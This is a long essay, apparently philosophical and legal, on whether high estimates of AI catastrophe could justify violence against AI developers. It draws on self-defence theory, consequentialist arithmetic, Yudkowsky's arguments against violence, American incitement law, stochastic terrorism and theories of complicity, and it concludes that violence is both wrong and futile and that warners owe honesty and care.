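Philosophers usually justify harming someone in defence in one of two ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021). The person may be liable, meaning they have no right against the harm, as a jealous man is when he tries to murder his rival. Or the harm may be the lesser evil. If an engineer diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, that person still has a right not to be killed, but the engineer may override it. This second justification requires the good to be much greater than the harm.

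Theories of liability have different implications for people who work on AI. On one theory, only blameworthy people are liable, which would exclude a researcher who reasonably believes her work makes AI safer. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks being responsible for a threat is enough. His example is a driver whose car goes out of control through no fault of her own. He argues that because she knew driving was risky, the pedestrian she is about to hit may kill her to save himself. Many philosophers find this view too harsh. Under it, anyone who took a job in AI knowing the dangers could be liable.

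A single engineer also contributes very little to the threat. Some writers hold that most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to be killed. Others reply with a case in which 110 helpers each pour a litre of water into a bath where a man is being drowned. It seems permissible for him to kill one of them to escape, even though no single litre makes a difference. A critic can therefore find a theory of liability that supports the second premise, though not one that most philosophers accept.

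No such theory makes a security guard's family or a neighbour liable. Harming them could be justified only as the lesser evil. McMahan, in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, allows that averting a disaster might sometimes justify killing even an innocent person who threatens nobody. If everyone's life is at stake, the good is so large that a lesser-evil argument hardly needs the premise about liability, but the attack would still have to avert the disaster.

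Ordinary defensive ethics requires a defender to have a reasonable chance of success and to do no more harm than necessary. *The Limits of Self-Defense* points out that a better option can have a lower probability of success, so the most forceful option isn't always right, even when it is the most likely to work. Someone who thinks a treaty campaign will probably fail may therefore still have to choose it over violence.

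The fourth premise is also weaker than a very high estimate makes it look. Someone who gives a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe has usually already allowed for treaties and protests, and expects them to fail. But they have also allowed for violence, and apparently don't expect that to work either. Peaceful methods had clearly not run out in 2026, when one resignation letter led three senators to back a bill together.

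Whether force is justified also depends on how imminent the threat is. *Self-Defense and Imminence* argues that force against an imminent attacker differs morally from force against people who pose other kinds of threat, and that different rules govern the two. An AI developer in 2026 is at most contributing to a system that nobody has yet built. Some philosophers reply that imminence matters only as a sign that force is necessary, since a defender may have to act early if waiting would be fatal. Even on this view, the defender has to show that nothing less harmful would work.

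John Locke gave a reason to reject the final premise, even for someone who accepts all the others. He thought that people who live under a common government give up the right to enforce justice privately, partly because they judge their own cases badly. They keep the right to defend themselves when there is no time to appeal to the law. That exception covers a person being strangled, but not someone worried about next year's AI models, who still has time to appeal to the law.

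### What a consequentialist should conclude

Act consequentialism, of which utilitarianism is the best-known form, holds that an act is right if no alternative would have better consequences. An act consequentialist does not care whether the victim is liable or whether the attacker has official authority, and so accepts most of the argument. The only remaining dispute is whether violence would help.

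Let p be the probability of catastrophe if nobody attacks and q the probability if somebody does. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe and H the harm done by the attack itself. Attacking is better than not attacking only if

(p − q) × L > H

The argument for violence depends on how much an attack would reduce the risk of catastrophe (p − q), not on how high the risk is (p). Someone who puts the risk at 99 per cent, and expects it to stay there after an attack, has no more reason to attack than someone who puts it at 1 per cent.

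An act consequentialist can't reject violence just because an attack would probably fail. By the formula, when everyone's life is at stake, even a tiny reduction in the risk could outweigh the harm of an attack. The consequentialist must instead believe that attacks leave the risk unchanged or increase it.

Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), published three days after the attack on Altman's home, makes the fullest case that a high estimate of catastrophe doesn't justify violence. He compares the would-be attacker to the parent of a child with terminal cancer who starts killing puppies. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, however sure the parent is of the diagnosis.

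Yudkowsky's main reason is that AI development is worldwide and everyone involved in it is replaceable. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI, its researchers would move to other companies, which would also buy the chips Google no longer wanted. If one scientist didn't make a discovery, another would a few months later. He thinks that stopping 5 per cent of AI research would only postpone everyone's death a little, whereas closing a coal-fired power station leaves the world slightly cooler. A ban therefore has to apply everywhere, because a system built in Iceland could kill people in California.

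Yudkowsky also asks his critics whether news of his arrest for attacking an AI company's headquarters would convince them that superintelligence would never arrive. It plainly would not. He adds that many people in 1945 believed nuclear weapons would eventually destroy their cities, yet they did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove it. Some of them worked for international controls instead.

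This reply is weakest if violence could delay AI development. One reader objected that closing Google's AI laboratory might give the world extra months to pass laws or make AI safer. The reader was defending lawful local measures, but an attacker could say the same about violence. Yudkowsky therefore also needs his claim that violence loses the movement public and political support. Another essay, *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, adds that campaigners can compete with companies and states in argument but would quickly lose a physical fight.

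Some supporters of rapid AI development taunt people worried about AI for not being violent. Yudkowsky takes this as further evidence that attacks would not threaten AI progress, because if they did, he argues, these supporters would be afraid of them. The evidence is modest, since people also post taunts for fun, and a commenter pointed out that one of his examples was a joke.

### Evidence from protest movements

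Research on protest offers indirect evidence for the claim that violence reduces support for a movement. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. They attribute much of the difference to participation, because far more people will join a march than an armed group. Chenoweth later reported that success rates had fallen since 2010, to under 34 per cent for nonviolent campaigns and 8 per cent for violent ones.

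These campaigns aimed to overthrow governments, end occupations or secede, whereas AI campaigners want several rival governments to adopt the same policy. The violent campaigns were also mostly armed insurgencies, so their failures are weak evidence about an attack by one person. And groups may choose violence because their situation is already hopeless, in which case violence did not cause all of the failures.

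Studies of public opinion come closer to the case of AI. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, on the forum LessWrong, described a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the protesters' cause (d = 0.25). Violent protest had an effect of −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The commenter was 80 per cent confident that violent protest probably doesn't work, but thought it unclear whether it backfires.

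Omar Wasow's 2020 study of American protests in the 1960s did find that violence backfired. Nonviolent civil rights protests moved white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans. But in experiments published by Brent Simpson and colleagues in 2022, radical tactics by one part of a movement increased support for its moderates. Moderates can benefit only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals, but in April 2026 several prominent critics blamed the whole movement for the attack.

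The research indicates that an attack is unlikely to help bring about a treaty. But it can't prove that every attack would do more harm than good, and a strict act consequentialist has no other grounds for ruling out violence.

### Lawful force and the airstrike dispute

Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and he says openly that such a treaty would depend on force. One poster whom Mowshowitz quotes saw a contradiction in this, arguing that if Yudkowsky accepts military force against a data centre, his only reason to oppose smaller acts of violence is that they work less well.

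Yudkowsky answers that lawful force is predictable and avoidable. A tax authority ultimately depends on people with guns, but citizens can avoid the guns by paying their taxes. In a well-run state, force comes from a few known sources whose rules people can learn, whereas they cannot predict whose house a stranger will decide to burn. Yudkowsky accepts that laws may be unjust, but he thinks ordinary people rightly feel safer with someone who calls for a law than with someone who calls for street violence. He wants Altman to face the same law against building superintelligence as everyone else and to have no other violence to fear.

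One reader, who lives in Russia, replied that some governments write laws so that everybody breaks them and nobody can avoid punishment. Another pointed out that when the English Parliament fought Charles I, it could justify its use of force by the norms it was defending, whether or not it counted as the state. These objections are good reasons not to treat every government's violence as lawful in Yudkowsky's sense, but they don't justify attacking a house in San Francisco, because such an attack is neither predictable nor avoidable.

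The dispute over airstrikes began with Yudkowsky's 2023 *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, which called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

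VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten uncooperative countries with nuclear weapons. In his own article, he asks governments to use conventional weapons even if the other side might retaliate with nuclear ones, but he does not propose nuclear threats. Yudkowsky says critics have also invented quotations in which he calls for "bombing" or "nuking" data centres. He says he spelled out the threat of force because wars often start when one country misjudges what another will fight over.

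Yudkowsky's critics have better grounds to complain about a remark he made in an unscripted interview before he wrote the article. He imagined a treaty between the United States and China that provided for the use of nuclear weapons. He later withdrew the remark and apologised, saying he didn't remember making it.

The *TIME* proposal was still extreme. It would allow governments to attack a country that had never signed the treaty and to risk millions of deaths. People can reasonably think it reckless as foreign policy. But it does not permit private attacks, just as supporting prisons does not mean approving of neighbours who lock burglars in a cellar.

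### Is it enough that violence would fail?

Some readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky spent so many pages on whether violence works, because it made them wonder whether he would approve of it if it did. A parent who tells a teenager not to shoplift because the shop has cameras has given a reason that doesn't apply in a shop without them. Likewise, an argument that violence is futile depends on facts about the AI industry that could change, or that an attacker may dispute.

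It may also miss what an attacker wants. According to a passage that a commenter quoted from the criminal complaint, Moreno-Gama wrote that he wanted to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere in my message". If prosecutors are right about this document, he meant the attack partly to prove his sincerity, and someone with that aim may not care whether he slows down the industry.

Mowshowitz replies that violence is ineffective and would be wrong even if it worked. He thinks people dwell on its ineffectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that it is immoral. Yudkowsky likewise says he chose an argument that could persuade people who are unmoved by moral appeals. When someone on Twitter asked whether he would support terrorism if it were practical, he said no and linked to his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. The essay argues that people are so prone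 to self-serving error that they should distrust the conclusion that they must do something terrible for the greater good.

Rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, can defend a firm prohibition for a similar reason. A rule that let anyone who sincerely expected a catastrophe use violence would also cover people whose fears are baseless, and it would cover both sides of the AI dispute. Mowshowitz notes that some enthusiasts have threatened their opponents, reasoning that AI will cure diseases and that anyone who delays it is therefore a murderer.

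A warner can consistently say both that violence is morally prohibited and that it would be futile. The moral prohibition should come first, because it doesn't depend on a forecast of what an attack would achieve.

### A bad inference that listeners may still make

The risk that belief in a likely catastrophe could lead to violence is not evidence about how AI will behave, although some critics argue that the belief must be false because of that risk. Yudkowsky mocks this argument by imagining laws of physics that check whether a fact could inspire violence before allowing it to be true. A murderer may exploit the fact that a certain poison is hard to detect, but that does not make the poison easier to detect. The danger of misuse can still be a reason to check a claim more carefully before publishing it.

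Refusing to be violent does not show that a warner is insincere, because someone can believe that the danger is extreme and also that attacking people is wrong and useless.

But an invalid inference can still be foreseeable. By mid-April 2026, hostile commentators were publicly insisting that high estimates imply violence, and a frightened listener could learn the argument from them as easily as from a campaigner. The commentators may bear some blame too, especially those who present violence as the test of sincerity. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) emphasizes the language of warnings. Wright, in explaining the attack, gives at least as much weight to the perception that powerful people were denying arguments like Yudkowsky's a fair hearing as to Yudkowsky's arguments themselves.

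Critics who accuse a warner of recklessness have to show that the warner knew some listeners might think a high estimate of catastrophe justifies violence, and that publishing the warning was not worth that risk. They don't have to show that a high estimate does justify violence. Pharmacists are in a similar position because they know some patients will reason that if two tablets help, ten must help more. That reasoning is terrible, but a pharmacist who expects it has to take it into account when deciding what to tell patients.

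## When a speaker answers for what listeners do

Many poor people in nineteenth-century Britain believed that corn dealers were starving them by keeping the price of bread high. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the press should be free to print this opinion. But he thought the state could justly punish someone who delivered it "to an excited mob assembled before the house of a corn-dealer", or who handed it round the same mob on a placard.

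Mill thought that a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that someone could be punished for saying so to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. His answer doesn't depend on whether the opinion is true. As The Spectator's *The Tweet Police* observes, he did not propose punishing agitators for libelling corn dealers or stirring up hatred of them. The difference is that a newspaper reader has time to hear the dealer's side, or to calm down, before acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* interprets the example this way and traces the same idea in the American law of incitement.

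### The American law of incitement

In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television reporter to film a rally. Hooded men, some of them armed, gathered round a burning cross. Brandenburg said that if the government went on suppressing white people, there might have to be "some revengeance taken". Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating crime as a means of political reform. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the justices reversed the conviction and set a new test. A state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if three things are true:

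- Intent: the speech is "directed to inciting or producing" a crime, so an accidental effect is not enough.
- Imminence: the crime would follow more or less at once.
- Likelihood: the speech will probably produce the crime.

Brandenburg said only that revenge "might" be necessary if something else happened first. A commentary on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* contrasts this with an immediate call for violence.

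The Court applied the test strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). Police were clearing anti-war demonstrators from a street when Gregory Hess said loudly, with an obscenity, that the demonstrators would take the street later. Indiana convicted him of disorderly conduct. The Supreme Court reversed this conviction too, because he had not addressed anyone in particular and his words were at worst a call for lawbreaking at some indefinite time.

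*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) was a harder case, because there had been violence. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, were boycotting white merchants. Charles Evers, an official of the civil rights organisation NAACP, told a crowd that anyone caught going into the "racist stores" would have their neck broken. Volunteers wrote down the names of people who broke the boycott, and over the years people fired shots into houses and threw bricks through windows. The merchants won $1.25 million in the state courts. The Supreme Court overturned the award, noting that nearly all the violence on record had come weeks or months after an earlier speech, and that the trial judge had found none after Evers's threat. It added that people are not liable merely because they belong to a group with some violent members.

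Someone who publishes a high estimate of the probability of catastrophe is much further from incitement than Evers was. The estimate does not urge a crime, nearly all readers do nothing unlawful, and a reader who does break the law may do so long afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared nearly seven months before the attack on Altman's home. A court following *Claiborne Hardware* would also refuse to hold PauseAI liable merely because the accused had once joined its Discord server. Andreessen's claim that people who publish such warnings are legally responsible has no support in the law of incitement.

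Other laws cover some speech that falls outside *Brandenburg*. In the 1990s, American anti-abortion activists published doctors' names on a website called the Nuremberg Files and crossed out the names of those killed by gunmen. In 2002 a federal appeals court held, by six votes to five, that the activists' posters and website amounted to threats. The Supreme Court ruled in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that a prosecutor in a threats case need only show recklessness. Detailed instructions can also create liability. After a hired killer followed a manual called *Hit Man*, another appeals court let the victims' relatives sue the publisher. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals.

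Negligence is the least settled area. A police officer sued the activist DeRay Mckesson over an object someone else threw during a 2016 protest in Baton Rouge, arguing that Mckesson had organised the protest carelessly. An appeals court let the claim proceed, but a trial court later ruled for Mckesson. In the abstract of a 2025 article on the danger of "negligent protest" claims, the legal scholar John Inazu argues that listeners and circumstances outside the speaker's control often determine what speech means and does.

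Judges consider a speaker's intent as well as the risk of harm, even if speech matters because it can cause harm. Kendrick's *Free Speech and Guilty Minds* explains why. Most of us have a strong intuition against strict liability for speech, which would make speakers pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Strict liability would also deter harmless speech. A journalist who had to compensate anyone an unbalanced reader attacked because of an article would avoid writing about wrongdoing by people with enemies.

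### What the law leaves open

A speaker can satisfy *Brandenburg* and still act wrongly. In *Should we ban dangerous speech?*, Howard (2018) distinguishes moral rights from legal ones. If you have a moral right to say something, anyone who stops you wrongs you, whereas a legal right alone means only that the law leaves the choice to you. We might want people to have a legal right to preach hatred because we don't trust officials to decide what counts as hatred, but that would not make preaching hatred morally acceptable.

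The reasons for a permissive law mostly concern the state, which can jail people, make mistakes and silence its opponents. They apply much less to a reader who thinks worse of a campaigner, or to a donor who stops giving. Democracies also draw the legal line in different places. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to encourage terrorism, including indirectly by glorifying past attacks. American law would not allow such a ban. A campaigner's moral responsibility can't depend on which country they are in, so we need a moral theory of when speakers are responsible for what listeners do.

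### Intervening acts

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959) examines how judges and ordinary people pick out the cause of an event. If a walker drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken and a breeze fans the flames until the forest burns, we say that the walker caused the fire. But if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, we say that the stranger caused it. Hart and Honoré concluded that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person normally breaks the chain of causation. On this view, if someone reads a warning about AI and then commits arson, the arsonist causes the fire and the warner does not.

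The principle doesn't excuse people who incite crimes. Hart and Honoré treated persuasion as a separate relation, in which one person gives another a reason to act and normally intends the result. A gang leader who talks a teenager into a stabbing is responsible for it, even though the teenager chose to do it. Someone who warns of a catastrophe and wants no violence has not, in this sense, persuaded anyone to commit it.

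Two exceptions matter for AI warnings. One is that the causal chain doesn't break if the second person was not acting freely, for instance because of severe mental illness. If Moreno-Gama was in acute psychosis, as his defence says, and if warnings influenced him, his alleged act may not break the chain between the warners and the harm. But helping to cause harm would still not make them blameworthy, any more than it did the neighbour who reported the flooded road.

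The other exception covers people who had a duty to guard against what happened. A house-sitter who leaves the front door open is still responsible for a burglary, even though the burglar acted freely, because keeping burglars out was part of the job. The therapists in the Tarasoff case were in a similar position. So a critic can accept everything Hart and Honoré wrote about free acts and still argue that warners have a duty to guard against violent readers. The two sides disagree about whether warners have that duty, and a theory of causation can't settle the question.

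### Scanlon's listeners

T. M. Scanlon, who later proposed the rescue principle, argued in his 1972 paper *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* that two kinds of harm can't justify the state in restricting speech. One is the harm listeners suffer by coming to believe something false. The other is the harm people cause by acts that speech led them to think were worth doing.

Scanlon based this on autonomy. He thought autonomous people must see themselves as entitled to decide what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting. They could not accept a government that hid arguments from them in case they were convinced, though they could accept one that stopped people from handing out weapons. Scanlon imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers how to make nerve gas from household ingredients and publishes the recipe. The state may stop the inventor because the recipe gives people a means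 to kill, whereas a political argument gives them only a reason.

An estimate of catastrophe is on the protected side of this line. It contains no instructions for causing harm, and it could lead to violence only by changing what someone believes. Even a pamphlet openly recommending arson would be protected in ordinary circumstances.

Many philosophers think this goes too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes Robert Amdur's objection that autonomous citizens also have an interest in not being murdered by people whom a speaker has incited. The theory also has trouble with fraud, since people can't run their own lives well if others are free to give them false information. Scanlon made the theory more complicated later in the 1970s and, according to Godfrey-Smith (2026), has now mostly disowned the paper.

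Scanlon's principle has a simpler limitation when the question is blame, since it restricts what governments may do to speakers. Scanlon never claimed that a speaker who foresees a murder and could prevent it by choosing different words has no reason to do so.

### Howard's duty not to endanger

Jeffrey Howard, a political theorist at University College London, argues in *Dangerous Speech* (2019) and several related articles that speakers have a moral duty not to encourage serious wrongdoing, whether or not the law should enforce it. His reasoning is roughly that we all have a duty not to put innocent people in danger without a good reason, and that encouraging others to commit violence puts innocent people in danger. He holds that the listener's own guilt does not cancel this duty and that the values that justify free speech do not override it.

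The third step conflicts with a simple reading of Hart and Honoré. In a 2019 review article, *Free Speech and Hate Speech*, Howard argues that someone who incites a killing can be fully to blame for inciting it, while the killer is fully to blame for giving in. Robert Nozick made a similar point in 1974, when he denied that responsibility is like a bucket with less left in it after each person takes a share. Howard also suggests that causing a death through another person can be worse than killing the victim oneself, because it makes two people wrongdoers.

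This seems right about incitement, but it is less clear how far the duty extends to people who don't encourage anyone to do harm. Howard's central example is a borderline case. In 2015 Dylann Roof murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina. His manifesto mentioned the website of the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. The site collected reports of crimes by Black people against white people, which a website could do without ever recommending a shooting. Howard thinks the site endangered people by presenting a whole group as inherently dangerous, and that Roof might never have become a killer without it and others like it.

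A critic could argue that AI warnings do the same to AI researchers. But Howard's duty has an exception, since he writes that we owe it to innocent people not to risk inspiring violence "in the absence of a compelling reason". Telling people that they may be in mortal danger is about as compelling a reason as a speaker can have, provided that the warning is honest and competent. The exception doesn't cover the Council's website, which told readers nothing that could protect them and gave a false picture of Black people.

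Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, also counts some misinformation as dangerous speech, usually because it invents a threat or denies a real one. This applies to both sides of the AI dispute. A careless warner may be endangering company staff for nothing if the danger is imaginary, and an executive who carelessly denies the danger may be endangering everyone else if it is real.

### Degrees of complicity

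Howard uses complicity to explain what social media companies owe, and his account can also be used to judge people who issue warnings. On his definition, people are complicit if they wrongly and foreseeably risk contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. A taxi driver who takes a passenger to a nightclub, where the passenger kills someone in a fight, has helped to cause the death but is not complicit, because the driver could not have foreseen it. Howard does not require accomplices to share the wrongdoer's aim, though the philosopher Christopher Kutz does. An arms dealer who sells to a murderous dictator may want only the money, but is still complicit in the killings.

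The word "wrongly" matters in this definition. A company that runs a car park can foresee that somebody will eventually commit a crime there. Only closing the car park would rule this out, but that would deprive the public of a useful service, so Howard requires the company to take reasonable steps such as installing good lights. Likewise, no one can address a million people about AI and be certain that none of them will turn violent. Only silence could guarantee that. Complicity theory instead requires a warner to take the steps that reduce the risk without too great a loss, including what the public would lose by not hearing the warning.

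Complicity also comes in degrees. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin grade it by how bad the main wrong is, how much the accomplice contributed, and how freely and knowingly the accomplice acted. They multiply these factors, though without expecting anyone to put exact numbers on them, so a tiny contribution to a terrible crime may deserve little blame. They then add blame if the accomplice shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A typical warner's contribution to any one attack is small and very uncertain, and the warner has only general knowledge of the risk and doesn't share the attacker's purpose.

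Sometimes complicity is justified. Howard discusses an aid agency that can reach starving people only by bribing a warlord, who spends the money on bullets. If the bribe saves enough lives, the agency should pay it. But the agency would still have contributed to killings and would owe something to the victims. A warner could be in a similar but milder position, with good reason to publish but also some responsibility to help prevent violence.

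Howard adds that some speech may be harmful only in bulk, which bears on heated language about AI. He suggests that one person who calls political opponents "traitors" probably does no wrong, but thousands of people doing it may weaken everyone's inhibitions against violence. If speakers have reason to expect that algorithms will collect and spread such remarks, each of them shares some fault. The platform may be at fault even when the speakers could not have expected this. This view is plausible, but it is hard to say how much one insult contributes to the harm, and the share may be too small to justify much blame.

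### Stochastic terrorism

Many people who blame speakers for a stranger's attack use the phrase "stochastic terrorism". "Stochastic" means random in a way that probabilities can describe. According to *Stochastic terrorism*, an encyclopedia entry, the term began in the early 2000s as a way of estimating the risk of terrorist attacks. A 2011 blog post popularised the present meaning. Popula's *Four Notes on Stochastic Terrorism* (2019) gives the early definition, in which the terrorist is a speaker who uses mass communication to stir up lone attackers whose acts are "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable". Some people have since dropped the emphasis on mass media and apply the term to almost any public demonisation of a person or group.

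Molly Amman, a former FBI profiler, and the psychologist J. Reid Meloy describe the process as a circuit. An originator uses hostile language about a group but avoids openly calling for violence. Amplifiers repeat the language, and eventually it reaches someone willing to act.

There is reasonable evidence that hostile speech can increase violence. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) found that when anti-refugee posts increased on Facebook, attacks on refugees in Germany rose more in towns where more people used the site. This difference disappeared during internet outages. David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared Rwandan villages that could receive the radio station RTLM during the 1994 genocide with villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about 10 per cent of participation in the killing to the broadcasts, though other researchers dispute this. Nathan Kalmoe (2014) found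 in experiments that mildly violent metaphors in political messages raised support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities.

All of this research concerns speech that attacks an enemy or uses the language of fighting, and none of it tested a forecast of danger that blames nobody. It therefore gives people who issue warnings good reason to avoid demonising anyone, but little reason to think that a probability estimate has the same effect.

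The blogger Scott Alexander objects that the idea of stochastic terrorism would condemn almost any serious accusation. Even a true claim that a politician is destroying democracy, or that a policy has killed hundreds of thousands of people, may lead someone who hears it to commit violence. People on every side of politics can therefore accuse their opponents of stochastic terrorism, and they do. Taking the idea seriously would mean forbidding the public to discuss the worst things that powerful people do.

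A little arithmetic supports him. If each listener independently has a probability r of responding with violence, and n people are listening, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose r is one in ten million. A message that reaches 10 million people then has a 63 per cent chance of producing an attack, and one that reaches 100 million is almost certain to. The same would be true of a film, a sermon or an accurate news report with the same r and audience size. Statistical predictability is a poor test of blame because it depends so heavily on the size of the audience.

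Another problem with blaming speakers for violence is that when an attack follows heated language, the connection feels obvious, and people rarely wait to find out whether it exists. In Tucson in 2011, a gunman wounded the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords and killed six people. Commentators immediately blamed Sarah Palin, whose political committee had published a map with crosshairs over Giffords's district and others. The map was a poor choice of image, but investigators never found evidence that it had influenced the gunman, who was severely mentally ill.

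Several of Alexander's readers wanted to keep part of the idea. One proposed that if you accuse someone of conduct so bad that it might lead others to attack them, you have a special duty to check your facts. The public may need to hear the accusation if it is true, but it may get an innocent person killed if it is false. Another reader replied that people should always check their facts. The first agreed but said the effort should rise with the possible harm, as it does in other risky activities. For example, a pharmacist checks every label but takes more care when the drug is morphine.

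The political theorist James Angove reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Stochastic terrorism* (2024), he argues that most discussions of the concept pay too little attention to lies and deceit. If deceit is what makes the worst cases so bad, the concept fits poorly when people sincerely report what they believe. These proposals replace the question of whether violence was predictable with a much better test of blame, which is whether the speaker was careful and honest.

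### Four speakers

Four invented speakers show where the theories disagree.

- Ada publishes an essay putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60 per cent. She explains her reasons and accuses nobody.
- Ben publishes the same essay but adds that the heads of three AI companies, whom he names, are murderers.
- Cleo reads Ada's essay aloud to an online group. She knows that one member has been saying somebody should burn down an executive's house.
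- Dan writes nothing until an arsonist attacks an executive's home, and then calls the arsonist a hero.

| Speaker | US incitement law | Scanlon in 1972 | Hart and Honoré | Howard's duty | Complicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Protected | State may not restrict | A free attacker breaks the chain | No breach | None, with reasonable care |
| Ben | Protected | State may not restrict to prevent violence | A free attacker breaks the chain | Possible breach | Small, but larger as part of a wave |
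| Cleo | Protected unless she intends an imminent attack | State may not restrict unless listeners cannot deliberate | Chain may hold if the man is ill or she had a duty to guard | Possible breach | Substantial if she takes no precautions |
| Dan | Protected | State may not restrict | Did not cause the past attack; responsible for another if he persuades someone | Breach | Possible for later attacks |

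Ada is not at fault under any of the theories merely for publishing a high number. She does not encourage anyone to misuse it, she has a serious reason to speak, and she could be sure of preventing misuse only by withholding the number from everyone else as well. Blaming her would require a different fault, such as carelessness in how she reached 60 per cent.

The theories disagree about Ben's case. Mill would let him print his accusation, since calling the three executives "murderers" is much like calling corn dealers starvers of the poor. But the word could matter to a reader who is wondering whether defensive violence is justified, because it suggests that the executives have lost their right not to be harmed. It also adds nothing to what readers need to know about the danger. Ben may reply that he sincerely thinks the executives are gambling with everyone's life, and that moral condemnation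 belongs in public debate. Both points are fair, but they justify calling the executives "reckless", not "murderers". Murderers normally intend to kill, and hardly anyone believes that AI executives do. Ben deserves some criticism for making a grave accusation that his own beliefs don't support, but he would not share the guilt of an attacker he never encouraged.

Cleo says exactly what Ada wrote, but her position is worse because she knows which listener is dangerous. She can easily report his threats, have the group's moderators remove him, or postpone the reading until they have. With millions of readers, Ada can be fairly sure that some are dangerous, but she doesn't know who they are and can't warn the others without reaching them too. The same difference, between a known person and an unknown one, separated the Tarasoff case from *Thompson*. If Cleo takes these steps, she can go ahead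 with the reading. If she does nothing and the man burns down a house, he is still responsible for his crime, but she is to blame for ignoring a danger she knew about.

American law would protect Cleo even then, unless she wanted the attack and it was about to happen. Mill would protect her less, because his example of the mob outside the house does not require the speaker to intend violence. If Cleo read the essay through a megaphone to an angry crowd outside the executive's door, Mill's principle might allow the state to punish her, but under *Brandenburg* a prosecutor would still have to prove that she meant to start an attack.

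Dan can't have contributed to a crime that was already over, but he may contribute to the next one, as Luigi Mangione's apparent influence on Moreno-Gama suggests. He also can't defend his praise of the arsonist as a warning, since he could describe the danger from AI just as well without it. Under Howard's duty he is clearly in the wrong, and in Britain he might face prosecution if a court classed the arson as terrorism and found that he was encouraging people to copy it. Scanlon's 1972 principle would protect him from punishment, as American law does. Someone can accept that protection and still blame Dan, because having a legal right to praise an arsonist doesn't morally excuse doing so.

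## How much care a warner owes before and in publishing an estimate

Ada, who published an estimate of 60 per cent and accused nobody, could still be at fault if she had reached the number carelessly. The best-known example of a harmful alarm, shouting "fire" in a theatre, comes from *Schenck v. United States* (1919). The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official who had mailed leaflets against the military draft. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that no protection of free speech would cover "falsely shouting fire in a theatre and causing a panic".

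Falsely shouting fire in a theatre was a poor comparison for Schenck's leaflets. They urged people to campaign for the law's repeal, and nobody showed that they had influenced a single reader, as Robin (2013) recounts in *Falsely Shouting Fire in a Theater*. But American courts still use the example for actual false alarms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Rereading Schenck v. United States* explains that a theatre audience has no time to check whether the shout is true. Readers of an essay about AI have time to check, like the newspaper readers in Mill's example.

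The example is more useful for deciding who deserves blame, as long as we keep the word "falsely". *Searching for the False Shout of "Fire"* (Powe, 2002) lists a president and a senator among the many people who have left the word out.

### The liar, the careless believer and the careful believer

On Christmas Eve 1913, the families of striking copper miners held a children's party upstairs in the Italian Hall in Calumet, Michigan. Someone reportedly shouted "fire". There was no fire, but people rushed for the stairs, fell and piled up. Michigan Tech's *Tragedy* puts the death toll at 73, almost 60 of them children. Powe suggests that Holmes had this disaster in mind, though that is a guess.

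Nobody ever identified the person who shouted, according to the state's memorial marker (Michigan DNR's *Italian Hall Tragedy*). Many witnesses blamed a man wearing the button of a local anti-union group. Robin mentions another possibility, that a child fainted and someone called for water, using a Finnish word that sounds like the Serbo-Croatian word for fire. Powe also describes an earlier panic that probably began with an honest mistake. In 1911 a film flared up during a show in Canonsburg, Pennsylvania, someone who apparently thought the building was burning shouted "fire", and twenty-six people died.

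Three different speakers could cause such deaths:

- A liar knows that there is no fire and shouts anyway.
- A careless believer sees a flash from the projector and shouts without looking again.
- A careful believer smells smoke, finds that a door is hot to the touch, and shouts. It later turns out that a boiler had overheated and nothing was going to burn.

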